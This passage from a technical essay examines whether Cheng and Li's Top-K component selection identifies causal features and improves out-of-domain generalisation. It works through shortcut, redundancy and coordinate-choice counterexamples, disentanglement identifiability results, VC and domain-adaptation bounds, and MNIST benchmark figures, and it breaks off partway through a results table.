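*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) gives a case in which training stopped too early. In its synthetic data, points lie on a windmill-shaped pattern, where one binary variable, A, selects the blade and another, B, selects the distance from the centre. B equalled A in 39,600 training points and was decided by a coin toss in another 400. A point's position reveals both variables exactly, so a perfect classifier for A exists. The ERM-trained network predicted A correctly for 99.97 per cent of new points when B equalled A, but for only 58.56 per cent when B was random, because it had used B, which has the simpler decision boundary. Giving the two kinds of data equal weight in training raised accuracy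 with random B only to 68.65 per cent. If a network like this served as the baseline, a component encoding B would probably outrank one encoding A.

Unlimited data do not always help either, because Assumption 3 only requires segments to encode the causal factors "primarily". Suppose that the encoder encodes the cause correctly in 70 per cent of images, so that z₁ equals the label 70 per cent of the time, independently of z₂. Across the two domains, z₂ equals the label 75 per cent of the time. When z₁ and z₂ disagree, the odds that z₂ is right are 0.75 × 0.3 to 0.25 × 0.7, or about 56 per cent. The best classifier on the pooled data therefore always predicts the value of z₂, and the scores are again −0.9 for the shortcut and −1.4 for the cause. To exclude this case, the theorem must assume that the causal segments encode the causal factors exactly, or at least well enough to predict the label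 better than the shortcut does.

### Shortcuts that are stable in training

Suppose instead that z₂ equals the label in every image from both training domains and differs from it only in the test domain. The classifier sign(z₁ + 2z₂) now makes no training errors, so no amount of training data can rule it out. The shortcut z₂ has an SF of 0 and an NC of 0.5, so it scores −0.5, while the cause z₁ scores −1.5. Taking the worst training domain makes no difference, because the shortcut works equally well in both.

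This case violates Assumption 2, so it does not contradict the theorem. But it limits the theorem's usefulness, since Cheng and Li themselves object that stable features need not be causal. The score is low for a stable feature that predicts nothing, such as the black border in the earlier example, because a sensible baseline ignores it. A stable feature that predicts the label without causing it can still score high.

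A related problem arises in Cheng and Li's benchmark of handwritten digits. Its four training domains show clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast digits, all with light strokes on a dark background, but one test domain inverts the brightness. A component that records the positions of bright pixels and one that records the shape of the stroke regardless of brightness both work in all four training domains. Scores from these domains give no reason to prefer the second component, so Theorem 1 cannot explain a gain on inverted digits.

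### Redundant components and components that interact

A cause that the baseline uses can also score no higher than noise. In the earlier example of a majority vote over three identical copies of the cause, each copy scored −1.5, the same as noise and as a spurious component that the vote ignores. This baseline never makes an error and the encoding is exact, so all the stated conditions of Theorem 1 hold, but the causal segments only tie with the spurious one. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption that rules out redundancy.

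Even unlimited data cannot determine the ranking here, because several classifiers fit the data equally well. For example, a classifier that uses only the first copy makes the same prediction as the majority vote on every real image. With that classifier, the first copy scores −0.5 and the other two score −1.5, although all three are identical.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls the general problem overdetermination. When several components are each enough to produce an effect, removing any one of them changes nothing, so methods that intervene on one component at a time systematically miss them. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives an exact mathematical version for an idealised network, in which inserting any one of several components from another input can flip a decision even though removing any one of them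 does not. Different quantities govern the two interventions, and in general neither bounds the other. A good sufficiency rate is therefore weak evidence of necessity, and vice versa.

Interaction is the opposite of redundancy. Let a and b be independent fair coin tosses with values +1 and −1, and let the label be their product, y = ab. This is the *exclusive or* function, which depends only on whether a and b match. Neither component alone carries any information about the label, but together they determine it.

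Suppose the baseline computes the product correctly. Overwriting component a at random leaves the prediction right half the time, so NC is 0.5. Keeping a and randomising b also gives a correct prediction half the time, so SF is 0.5. Each component scores −1.0, above noise at −1.5 but below a lone cause at −0.5. As with the two digits whose sum decides the label, the advantage over noise comes entirely from necessity. In the proof sketch, a causal segment keeps predictions correct when everything else is random, but here it does so only half the time. Both components still rank above noise, but if K is too small to include both, the new classifier can only guess.

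A baseline trained for a limited time is also more likely to rely on a simple shortcut when the true cause is an interaction. Qiu and colleagues used products of this kind, called parities, as the true feature, with as many as ten inputs. The computation needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the baseline relies on the shortcut instead, the components of the interaction score no better than noise.

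### The choice of coordinates changes the scores

The examples so far use a fixed set of components, but a representation has no unique set of components, as Cheng and Li point out. One can apply any invertible map φ to the encoder's output and have the classifier invert φ before classifying. Every prediction stays the same, but overwriting one coordinate of the new vector generally changes several coordinates of the old one.

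The effect on the ranking can be large. Take the accurate baseline, which always predicts z₁, and replace z₁ and z₂ by their sum and difference:

u₁ = z₁ + z₂, u₂ = z₁ − z₂.

Since u₁ + u₂ = 2z₁, the classifier sign(u₁ + u₂) makes the same predictions as before on real images. It guesses if an intervention makes the sum zero. With the same two domains, u₁ scores about −0.86 and u₂ about −1.36, compared with −0.5 for z₁ and −1.5 for z₂.

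With K = 1, the procedure now keeps u₁, a mixture of the cause and the shortcut. u₁ determines the label when z₁ and z₂ agree, but is zero and gives no information about the label when they disagree. A classifier trained on u₁ is 95 per cent accurate in domain A and 80 per cent in domain B. In a new domain where the shortcut always indicates the wrong label, the classifier can only guess. Applied to the original coordinates, which contain the same information, the same procedure would have produced a classifier that was right every time.

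Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that an encoder cannot, in general, learn the right coordinates from images alone. If independent factors z generate the images, there are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. For example, rotating two independent standard Gaussian variables by 45 degrees gives two new independent standard Gaussian variables. A model built on z and a model built on f(z) can produce identical distributions of images, so the images alone do not determine which factors are the real ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

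The theorem does not rule out recovering the true factors when the data have helpful structure and the learning method favours the right solution. Locatello and colleagues looked for such cases by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

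Cheng and Li have class labels and data from several domains, so their setting is not purely unsupervised. But the two errors they minimise to train an encoder E and a generator G use neither class labels nor domain labels. Both errors are zero if E and G invert each other perfectly, and they stay zero if we apply φ to the coordinates after E and undo it before G. If G is fixed in advance, the encoder adopts G's coordinates, which depend on how G was trained.

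The segments must satisfy *semantic alignment*, which means that segment k is an invertible function of the same underlying factor C⁽ᵏ⁾ in every domain. The formal definition also requires P(Y | C⁽ᵏ⁾) to be the same in all domains for every segment. Taken literally, this second requirement generally rules out the spurious segments of Assumption 2, because their relation to the label varies across domains.

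### What it takes to recover the components

*Causal representation learning* studies when one can recover latent causes from data such as images. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) sets out two standards of success. In component-wise recovery, each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true variable. In block-wise recovery, each learned block is an invertible function of one true block, and the variables inside it may remain mixed. Segment scoring needs only block-wise recovery, because an intervention replaces the whole segment and so mixing within it does not affect the score. This is a good reason to score segments rather than single coordinates, provided that the segment boundaries are in the right places.

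Even block-wise recovery needs more than a reconstruction error, and many results rely on interventions on the latent variables. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reviews the case in which the observations are linear mixtures of the latent variables. In this case, intervening on every latent variable at least once is enough to recover each variable up to mixing with its direct causes. Recovering each variable individually, up to scale and order, requires linear relations among the latent variables and a *hard* intervention on each one, which cuts it off from its causes.

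*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows nonlinear mixtures and does not require knowing which variables changed between environments. For n latent variables, its guarantee requires at least 2n + 1 sufficiently different environments, plus one for each link in the network of dependencies between the variables. Eight variables therefore require at least 17 environments. Even then, each recovered variable may still be mixed with some of its direct causes. These conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary, but Cheng and Li train on only four domains in their digit experiments and two in their experiments with photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.

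Methods for finding causal components have so far worked less well in practice than in theory. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested one method from each of three families on a real optical device with five known controls: the brightness of red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarising filters. None of the methods consistently recovered the controls. A method that relies on interventions was given 60,000 images, with a separate intervention on each control. The factors it recovered had a mean correlation of 0.29 with the true ones, compared with 0.89 when the images came from a noise-free simulator. The real images did contain the necessary information, because a simple model trained with the true control values recovered them reliably. If methods designed to find causal components fail on a device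 with five controls, fixed blocks of a pretrained network's output are unlikely to match causal factors by chance.

### Recombined vectors that never occur naturally

Both interventions combine parts of different images, and the result may be a vector that no image produces. In the sum-and-difference example, exactly one of u₁ and u₂ is nonzero for every real image, but overwriting one of them can make both nonzero or both zero. The classifier was not trained on such vectors, yet its outputs on them affect the score. The majority vote has the same problem, because the three copies are identical for every real image and overwriting one can make them disagree.

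Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, state that swapping coordinates between natural vectors always gives another natural vector if and only if the set of natural vectors is a Cartesian product. In such a set, every value of a coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. A disc is not a Cartesian product. Combining the horizontal position of its rightmost point with the vertical position of its topmost point gives a point outside the disc, at √2 times the radius from the centre.

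Wang and Jordan had reached the same condition in a different way. They call it *independent support* and show that, under a mild assumption, disentangled features must have it. The features may still be correlated, as long as every combination of their values is possible. So if swapping segments produces impossible vectors, the segments are probably not separate factors.

Impossible vectors can make a useless component look necessary. Grant and colleagues construct a linear classifier that predicts the sign of

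h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

for a representation in which h₁ and h₂ are always equal. On natural inputs they cancel out, and only h₃ and h₄ matter. Take an input with the values (1, 1, 1, 1), whose output is +1, and replace h₂ with the value 3 from another input. The output becomes −1 and the prediction flips. The necessity test would therefore favour h₂, although deleting h₁ and h₂ together would leave every natural prediction unchanged. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

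In deeper networks, an unnatural vector can also activate units that are inactive on natural inputs, and these may produce the expected answer through a pathway the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to test whether they could be detected. On a pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an altered vector lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway. Checking that recombined vectors look normal is therefore not enough to rule out such pathways.

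Their results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on individual units working outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30 per cent for one specially trained intervention on a grammar task. Interventions that Liu and Chen optimised to succeed also tended to work through the planted pathways. Top-K selection draws its replacements at random and usually feeds them to a small classifier, so hidden pathways are probably less of a concern than the cancellation described above, which can occur without hidden units.

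A segment may also score higher simply because its values vary more between images, so the intervention changes them more. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a control for a vision model that would suit Top-K selection well. It compares the effect of an intervention with the effect of an arbitrary change of the same size at the same place. Only the difference between the two effects is evidence for the component.

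### Making a causal reading more plausible

Most of these failures arguably have remedies, and the most natural is to train on more diverse domains. Because the score uses the worst domain, this can lower the score of a shortcut but cannot raise the score of a cause that the baseline ignores. For example, if the baseline still follows z₂ and we add a domain C in which z₂ agrees with the label only 5 per cent of the time, the worst-case SF of z₂ rises to 0.95 and its score falls to −1.45. That is just below the score of the cause, which remains at −1.4, level with noise.

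Diversity among the domains helps more earlier in the procedure, when ERM trains the baseline. Across the three domains together, z₂ agrees with the label only 52 per cent of the time, so ERM relies on z₁ instead. The scores then come from a better baseline and rank the components correctly. Adding domains helps only if the shortcut's relationship to the label varies between them.

Alignment is harder to secure, but there is some evidence that networks separate features without help. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, almost all the neurons that had learned the shortcut kept encoding it, while others gradually came to encode the true feature. These were small networks on synthetic data, where the two features used separate inputs. In an ordinary image model, a user could at least test for independent support with Wang and Jordan's score, which needs no labels. Training an encoder with labels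 for the factors would be more reliable, but anyone who has a label for "water" can discard the water directly and has less need of a ranking.

Intervening on groups of components solves the problems of redundancy and interaction. Overwriting all three copies of the cause gives an NC of 0.5, and keeping all three gives an SF of 0, so the group scores −0.5, the same as a lone cause. The two components of the exclusive or also score −0.5 as a pair. Eight segments form only 255 possible groups, so a user can test them all. But 512 single coordinates form 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples, so a user has to decide in advance which components might belong together.

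## Does keeping fewer components make the predictor simpler, and does that improve generalisation?

Top-K selection needs scores that rank the components correctly to remove shortcuts, but not to make the classifier simpler. A classifier that uses three components comes from a smaller hypothesis class than one that uses ten, even if the three are chosen at random. If a smaller class were enough to improve generalisation, Top-K selection could help even when its scores have no causal meaning.

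Cheng and Li give no bound to support this argument. Standard learning theory can supply one, but only for new images from the training domains.

### How much capacity selection removes

The usual measure of capacity for a class of binary classifiers is its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split three points that don't lie on one line in all eight ways, but can't split any set of four points in all sixteen. In general, linear classifiers on p inputs have a VC dimension of p + 1.

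Cheng and Li do not report how many segments they use or how many numbers each contains, so suppose there are 10 segments of 16 numbers each. Linear classifiers on all 160 numbers have a VC dimension of 161. Keeping 3 segments leaves 48 numbers and reduces the VC dimension to 49.

A bound that Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, take from the textbook literature converts these figures into error rates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of a classifier exceeds its training error by at most

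√( 8 · [V · (ln 2n + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n ),

where V is the VC dimension and n the number of training examples. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.52 for ten segments and 0.29 for three. Both guarantees are weak, since a coin toss achieves an error of 0.5. Their ratio is more informative, because the bound shrinks roughly with the square root of V.

The bound limits only the gap between training error and true error. A classifier restricted to three segments cannot fit the training data better than the best classifier that uses all ten, and it usually fits worse. Selection therefore improves the guarantee on true error only if it lowers the bound by more than it raises the training error.

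### What each extra feature costs

VC bounds have to hold for every possible distribution, which makes them pessimistic. In simple cases one can calculate the average cost of extra features exactly. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, do this for least-squares regression with Gaussian inputs. If the true relationship is linear, the noise has variance σ², and the p chosen features lose no information about the target, the expected squared error on new data exceeds the best possible by

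σ² · p / (n − p − 1).

The excess comes from errors in estimating the p weights. With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, the excess is about 0.250 for 200 features and about 0.020 for 20. With 100,000 examples, it is 0.002 for 200 features and 0.0002 for 20, so keeping fewer features reduces it by only about 0.002. With 900 features and 1,000 examples, it is about 9, nine times the noise variance.

The selected features must lose no information about the target, a condition met by any set that contains the target's *Markov boundary*, the smallest feature set that makes every other feature uninformative. Dropping a member of the boundary adds a second term to the error, which is the part of that member's contribution that the remaining features cannot predict. More data do not reduce this term. In the example with 20 features and 1,000 examples, one more useless feature adds only about 0.001 to the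 error, so any feature that lowers the attainable error by more than that is worth keeping. The boundary also has to be known. In Wan and colleagues' simulations, restricting a model to the true boundary often helped, but restricting it to an estimated one rarely did.

The variance argument can be tested. If Top-K selection works by reducing overfitting, it should improve accuracy on new images from the *training* domains too, and the improvement should be largest when labelled examples are scarce.

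### Sparse predictors need separated components

Whether a few components can hold all the relevant information depends on how the encoder arranges it. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) analyse this in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* by dividing a predictor's error into two parts. Using a smaller class of predictors reduces *estimation error*, which comes from having too few examples, but can increase *approximation error*, which is the error that even the best predictor in the class makes.

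They compare a representation whose coordinates match the true factors with one that mixes the factors through an invertible linear map L. Both contain the same information. If the classifier can use every coordinate, ordinary maximum-likelihood training produces the same predictions from both, so separating the factors brings no advantage.

A limit on the number of coordinates changes this. Let W be the ideal weights on the true factors, and suppose most of them are zero. On the mixed representation, the ideal weights are W · L⁻¹, where many of those zeros can become nonzero. A sparse classifier on the true factors then has lower estimation error and no added approximation error, but one on the mixed coordinates may be unable to express the ideal rule.

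In the earlier example with sums and differences, the rule "follow z₁" needs only one of the original components, but it needs both u₁ and u₂.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the argument with simulated regressions on frozen representations. They compared lasso, a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, with ridge, a penalty that only shrinks them. Lasso on separated factors did best when 5 per cent of the factors mattered and there were very few examples. With more examples, all methods performed about equally well. Training and test data came from the same distribution, so the experiment supports the claim about overfitting but provides no evidence about new domains.

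Segments make the requirement easier to meet. If L mixes numbers only within a segment, irrelevant segments stay irrelevant and selecting whole segments adds no approximation error, but mixing across segments is still a problem.

Sparsity can also help an encoder learn separated factors. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, an encoder that serves many tasks with the sparsest possible predictors must separate the factors. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks that depend on different small subsets of the factors. Cheng and Li have one task and impose sparsity only after the encoder is finished, so sparsity does not help their encoder separate the factors.

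### The price of choosing

The calculations so far assume that someone fixed the three segments before looking at the data. Top-K selection uses the data to choose among 120 sets of three, and some of those sets will fit chance patterns in the sample better than others. The procedure can return a classifier on any of the 120 sets, so its hypothesis class is the union of 120 smaller classes, one for each set.

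The cost is easiest to see for a finite class of N classifiers. By a standard bound in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*, training error and true error differ by at most

√( [ln N + ln(2/δ)] / 2n )

for all of them at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Allowing 120 subsets multiplies N by 120, which adds ln 120 ≈ 4.8 to the sum under the root. Taken alone, that term is worth about 0.05 with 1,000 examples.

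Selecting from more candidates makes the generalisation bound looser. A *sparse autoencoder* represents a network's activations with a long list of latents, only a few of which are active at once. Choosing 16 of 16,384 latents adds about 125 to the numerator under the bound's square root. With 1,000 examples, that term alone would make the bound about 0.25.

The same reasoning applies to linear classifiers, although they form an infinite class. *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions* (2024) proves that linear classifiers free to use any M of d inputs have a VC dimension of at most 6M · ln(ed/M), which is about 761 for 16 of 16,384 inputs. The VC dimension would be 17 if the 16 inputs were fixed in advance, and 16,385 if all the inputs were used. Selection therefore still removes most of the capacity, but the bound is about 45 times the VC dimension for 16 fixed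 inputs.

*High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression* (Abramovich and Grinshtein, 2017) chooses features with a penalty closely related to this VC dimension, and proves corresponding lower bounds on the worst-case error of any method. The extra error from selection is therefore not just an artefact of a loose proof. A particular selection rule may still add less error. For example, if the same three segments would score highest in almost every sample, the choice hardly depends on which sample was drawn.

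*Sample splitting* removes the penalty for choosing the subset from the data. One part of the data is used to train the baseline, score the components and set K, and a separate part is used to train the final classifier. Because the chosen subset doesn't depend on the second part, the ordinary bound for that subset applies. However, fewer examples remain for training. The following table applies the VC bound to 60,000 examples, with a tenth of them set aside for selection in the last column.

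| Choice | Same data select and train | Separate data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 segments (16 numbers each) | 0.290 | 0.303 |
| 16 of 16,384 latents | 0.214 | 0.180 |

Splitting is clearly worthwhile for thousands of latents, but its drawbacks outweigh its benefits for a handful of segments. Cheng and Li describe no such split, which matters little for complexity if they have only a few segments.

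None of these figures include the encoder. An encoder pretrained on other data is a fixed function and adds nothing to the bounds. In their controlled setting, however, Cheng and Li train the encoder on the source images, so the components depend on the same sample as the classifier. A complete bound would have to cover every encoder that training might have produced. Their encoder is trained without labels and so cannot memorise them, which probably makes the problem less severe. Splitting the data between scoring and retraining does not solve it, because the encoder would still have been trained on both parts.

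### What changes in a new domain

Even a perfect guarantee for photographs would not cover sketches. The standard way to extend it comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In the form that *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses, the error of a classifier h in a test domain T satisfies

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + d + λ,

where S is the training domain. The *divergence* d takes any two classifiers in the class, compares how often they disagree in S and in T, and records the largest difference over all pairs. The *best joint error* λ is the lowest total error, summed over both domains, that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

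To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the test domain, the error of h is at most its rate of disagreement with h* plus the error of h*. That rate of disagreement is at most d higher than in the training domain, where it is at most the error of h plus the error of h*. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

Selection shrinks the class of classifiers. This can lower d but not raise it, because d is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, and it can raise λ but not lower it, because λ is a minimum over classifiers. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case: a class that contains only the two constant classifiers has zero divergence between any two domains, but with two equally common labels its λ is 1, which makes the bound useless.

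The running example shows the same trade-off. Component z₁ equals the label, and z₃ is noise. The shortcut z₂ agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in training domain A but only 5 per cent of the time in test domain C. The table gives the terms of the bound for the linear classifier with the lowest error in A.

| Components kept | Error in A | d | λ | Bound for C | Actual error in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
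| All three | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| z₁ only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z₂ only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

With all the components available, one classifier can use z₁ and another z₂. They disagree on 10 per cent of inputs in A and 95 per cent in C, so d is 0.85. Keeping only z₁ or only z₂ rules out this pair of classifiers and reduces d to zero, because each component takes its two values equally often in both domains. The divergence is therefore the same whether we keep the cause or the shortcut. Only λ differs, and calculating it requires labels from the test domain.

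Researchers often assume that λ is small and concentrate on d. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) warns that methods which alter the representation also alter λ. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) notes the same trade-off when the class of classifiers is restricted, which makes the divergence tighter but the best joint error higher. In domain adaptation, researchers can at least estimate d from unlabelled images from the test domain. Cheng and Li's test domains are entirely unseen, so they can't measure either term or use the bound to choose which segments to keep.

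Deleting a component can raise λ even if the component has no direct connection with the label. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the training inputs lie between −1 and 0 and the test inputs between 1 and 2. The label is 1 in the upper half of the training interval and in the lower half of the test interval. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is correct in both domains, so λ is 0. Shifting both intervals onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the domains match perfectly, so d is 0. But every classifier is then wrong about each point in exactly one of the two domains, so λ is 1.

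The shift amounts to deleting a component that records which domain an input came from. Here that component is needed to interpret the other one, even though it looks like an ideal candidate for removal. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes work by Johansson and colleagues that traces failures of this kind to λ and to representations that cannot be inverted. Discarding components usually makes a representation non-invertible.

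### Bounds for causal features

Causal assumptions offer a way to control λ without labels from the test domain. Tople and colleagues use such assumptions to study privacy, because an overfitted model can reveal whose data trained it. They compare a *causal* model, which uses only the direct causes of the label, with an *associational* model, which may use every feature.

The theorem assumes that all the causes are observed, that the label depends on them in the same way in both domains, and that the causal class contains the best possible rule. It also assumes *overlap*, which means that every input that can occur in the test domain can also occur in the training domain.

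If the causes determine the label exactly, then for either model, test-domain error exceeds training error by at most the sum of an overfitting term, a divergence between the domains, and the test-domain error of the rule that is best in the training domain. The causal class is a subset of the associational class, so its VC dimension and divergence are no higher. Its best rule is also the same in both domains, so the last term is zero. The bound for the causal model is therefore no higher than the bound for the associational model.

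Only the last term involves causation. The overfitting term and the divergence shrink for *any* subset of the features, including one that contains only the shortcut. Under the stated assumptions, the last term is also zero for the associational model, at least when the inputs are discrete. A rule that makes no errors in the training domain is right about every input that can occur there, and overlap means the test domain contains no other inputs. In this case, the theorem's advantage for causal models comes entirely from their smaller hypothesis class.

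Tople and colleagues illustrate the theorem with digits whose colour perfectly predicts the label in training. An associational model may then use colour alone and fail when the colours change. But this example violates the theorem's overlap assumption, because digits in the "wrong" colour never occur in training. The example would fit if the theorem required overlap only for the causes. The causal rule would still work on new combinations of shape and colour, where the associational rule could fail. The theorem would then give a reason other than simplicity to prefer causes.

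If the label is partly random given its causes, Tople and colleagues show only that the causal model has the smaller error bound in the worst case. An associational model can predict better in the training domain and can have the smaller bound for some test domains.

These comparisons are between upper bounds on error, and the classifier with the lower bound does not necessarily have the lower error. In the table above, keeping all three components gives a bound of 0.85 but an actual error of zero. The theorem also applies only to the true set of causes. If Top-K selection misses a cause, the class may no longer contain the best rule, and the guarantee no longer holds.

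Yang and colleagues bound the *PNS risk*, the sum of the two failure rates SF and NC, instead of the classification error. In the limit, their first theorem amounts to

risk_T ≤ β · (M_S + 2 · SF_S) + η,

where M_S and SF_S are the agreement rate and the sufficiency failure in training. The factor β is the largest ratio by which any kind of example is more common in the test domain than in training. The term η covers inputs that never occur in training: their probability multiplied by the worst risk on them.

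These terms are large for the shifts that matter most. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of the training images. If they made up a quarter of the test domain, β would be at least 21. Even if M_S + 2 · SF_S were only 0.07, the bound would then be about 1.5, while a coin toss achieves a PNS risk of 1. If the test domain consists of sketches and training included none, nearly all the inputs may fall under η, which cannot be estimated from the training data. Reading the risk as a statement about PNS also requires assuming that nothing confounds the representation and the label, and that the effect is monotonic.

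Their second theorem covers finite samples and includes an explicit measure of complexity. The encoder produces a probability distribution over representations for each image, and the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of this distribution from a fixed prior, averaged over the images. It measures how much information the representation carries about the image, in units called nats. The number of components does not appear in it, but dropping components can only lower the KL divergence, so Top-K selection would reduce this measure too. However, Cheng and Li's encoder maps each image to a single point, whose KL divergence from a continuous prior is infinite.

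As printed, the bound is also too weak to be useful. It limits the difference between the true and the measured SF to the sum of the average KL divergence, a constant that must exceed the expected KL divergence, and a term that shrinks with the sample size. A representation that determines a balanced two-way label must carry at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information. The first two terms therefore add up to about 1.4 or more, however large the sample, but a difference between two error rates cannot exceed 1. The theorem also takes the encoder's parameters as given, so again the bound does not account for learning the encoder from the same data.

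### Does simplicity favour causes?

These bounds assume features that are already causal or invariant. The argument for Top-K selection would be stronger if preferring simple predictors led to the causes without prior knowledge of what they are.

*Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) proves that, in a special model, ridge and lasso reduce the error from hidden common causes in the same way that they reduce the error from overfitting. In this model, hidden sources affect both the inputs and the target, so a regression picks up non-causal correlations that more data do not remove. If each source enters the inputs and the target with random, unrelated strengths, the resulting error in the weights has the same distribution as the error from overfitting, with the number of hidden sources playing the role of the sample size. The paper also proves that functions from a class that is not too rich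 generalise from observational data to interventions.

Janzing calls this model highly idealised and asks readers not to quote the result without its assumptions. Those assumptions do not fit Waterbirds, where a single strong link connects background and label. Janzing also points out that cross-validation cannot set the strength of the penalty, because held-out data from the same distribution contain the same confounding. Choosing K by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains has the same weakness.

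Without such assumptions, the simplest rule can easily be a spurious one. The Set Covering Machine, an older algorithm, looks for the shortest list of yes-or-no conditions that classifies the data well. In *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) observe that nothing prevents it from relying on spurious associations. They still search for short rules, but add a statistical test that rejects a condition if the labels of the examples it settles depend on the environment they came from. They prove that, under their assumptions, a rule that exactly satisfies the invariance conditions, whatever its length, uses all of the label's direct causes and none of its effects.

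### When counting inputs is misleading

So far, complexity has mainly meant the number of inputs. *Rejoinder* (2007), a reply in a discussion of risk minimisation, calls such a count only the simplest way to measure the complexity of a class. Counting works best when examples far outnumber weights. Large networks often have more weights than examples, and VC bounds then typically exceed 1, so they provide no information. The least-squares formula fails as well. Wan and colleagues note that once p approaches n, one has to replace the number of features with an effective complexity that depends on the type of model.

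A linear classifier's complexity can instead be measured by the length of its weight vector. If the weight vector has length at most B and the input vectors have length at most R, the complexity term is about B · R / √n, another standard result in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. The number of components in each input vector does not appear in this term. For a fair comparison, the weights must be large enough to separate the classes by a fixed margin, for example with scores of at least +1 for one class and at most −1 for the other.

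By this measure, the effect of selection depends on which components it removes. Suppose a representation has 160 components of typical size 1, and the classifier needs only 48 of them. Removing the other 112 reduces the length of the input vectors from about 12.6 to 6.9 and leaves the useful weights unchanged, so B · R falls by 45 per cent and the predictor is simpler in the sense that the argument for selection requires.

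Removing redundant components does not make the classifier simpler, as measured by B · R. Suppose the inputs are ten identical copies of a cause, each +1 or −1. A weight of 0.1 on each copy gives scores of ±1, with a weight norm B of about 0.32 and an input norm R of about 3.2, so B · R is 1. If selection keeps only one copy, with a weight of 1, then B and R are both 1 and their product is unchanged.

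If each copy also contains independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, a classifier that uses one copy has fewer weights than one that averages ten, but it gives the wrong sign 16 per cent of the time instead of less than 0.1 per cent. When inputs outnumber examples, removing features can also increase the error of minimum-norm regression, which chooses the smallest weights that fit the data.

In Top-K selection, the retrained classifier is usually small and is trained on many more examples than it has weights, so counting its inputs is a reasonable way to measure its complexity. But the whole predictor includes the encoder, which may have millions of weights that selection doesn't change. Counting the surviving segments is therefore not enough to support the claim about "controlling hypothesis complexity". Cheng and Li could compare the classifiers' weight lengths and margins before and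 after selection, or check whether the advantage shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but they report neither.

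## What gains have been measured, and does selection or retraining produce them?

Cheng and Li report that, on unseen domains, top-K selection beats its best rival's average by about 14 percentage points on altered handwritten digits and by nearly 6 points on pictures in four visual styles. But unlike ordinary training, their procedure fits a second classifier and may use an encoder trained for a different purpose, in addition to discarding components. Other researchers have raised worst-group accuracy by as much as 40 points mainly by refitting a classifier on better data, so a large gain does not by itself show that selection works.

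### Digits in eight styles

The main test uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Cheng and Li made eight versions of it and treated each as a domain. The four training domains contain clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast digits. The digits in the four test domains are rotated by 20 degrees, inverted (dark strokes on a light background), thickened, or both thinned and reduced in contrast.

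They compared Top-K selection with ERM and six other methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ERM and the two strongest rivals (IRM and an IRM-based version of Yang and colleagues' CaSN). The first column gives the average over the four training domains.

| Method | Training domains | Rotated | Inverted | Thick | Thin | Unseen average, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.97 | 92.75 | 9.79 | 90.67 | 38.41 | 57.91 |
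| IRM | 99.38 | 97.24 | 38.25 | 97.38 | 55.71 | 72.15 |
| CaSN (IRM) | 97.93 | 97.13 | 39.25 | 96.43 | 58.99 | 72.95 |
| Top-2 | 95.87 | 95.86 | 83.42 | 94.48 | 75.29 | 87.26 |
| Top-3 | 96.02 | 95.52 | 85.43 | 94.73 | 75.83 | 87.38 |
| Top-4 | 96.07 | 95.64 | 80.93 | 94.84 | 75.12 | 86.88 |

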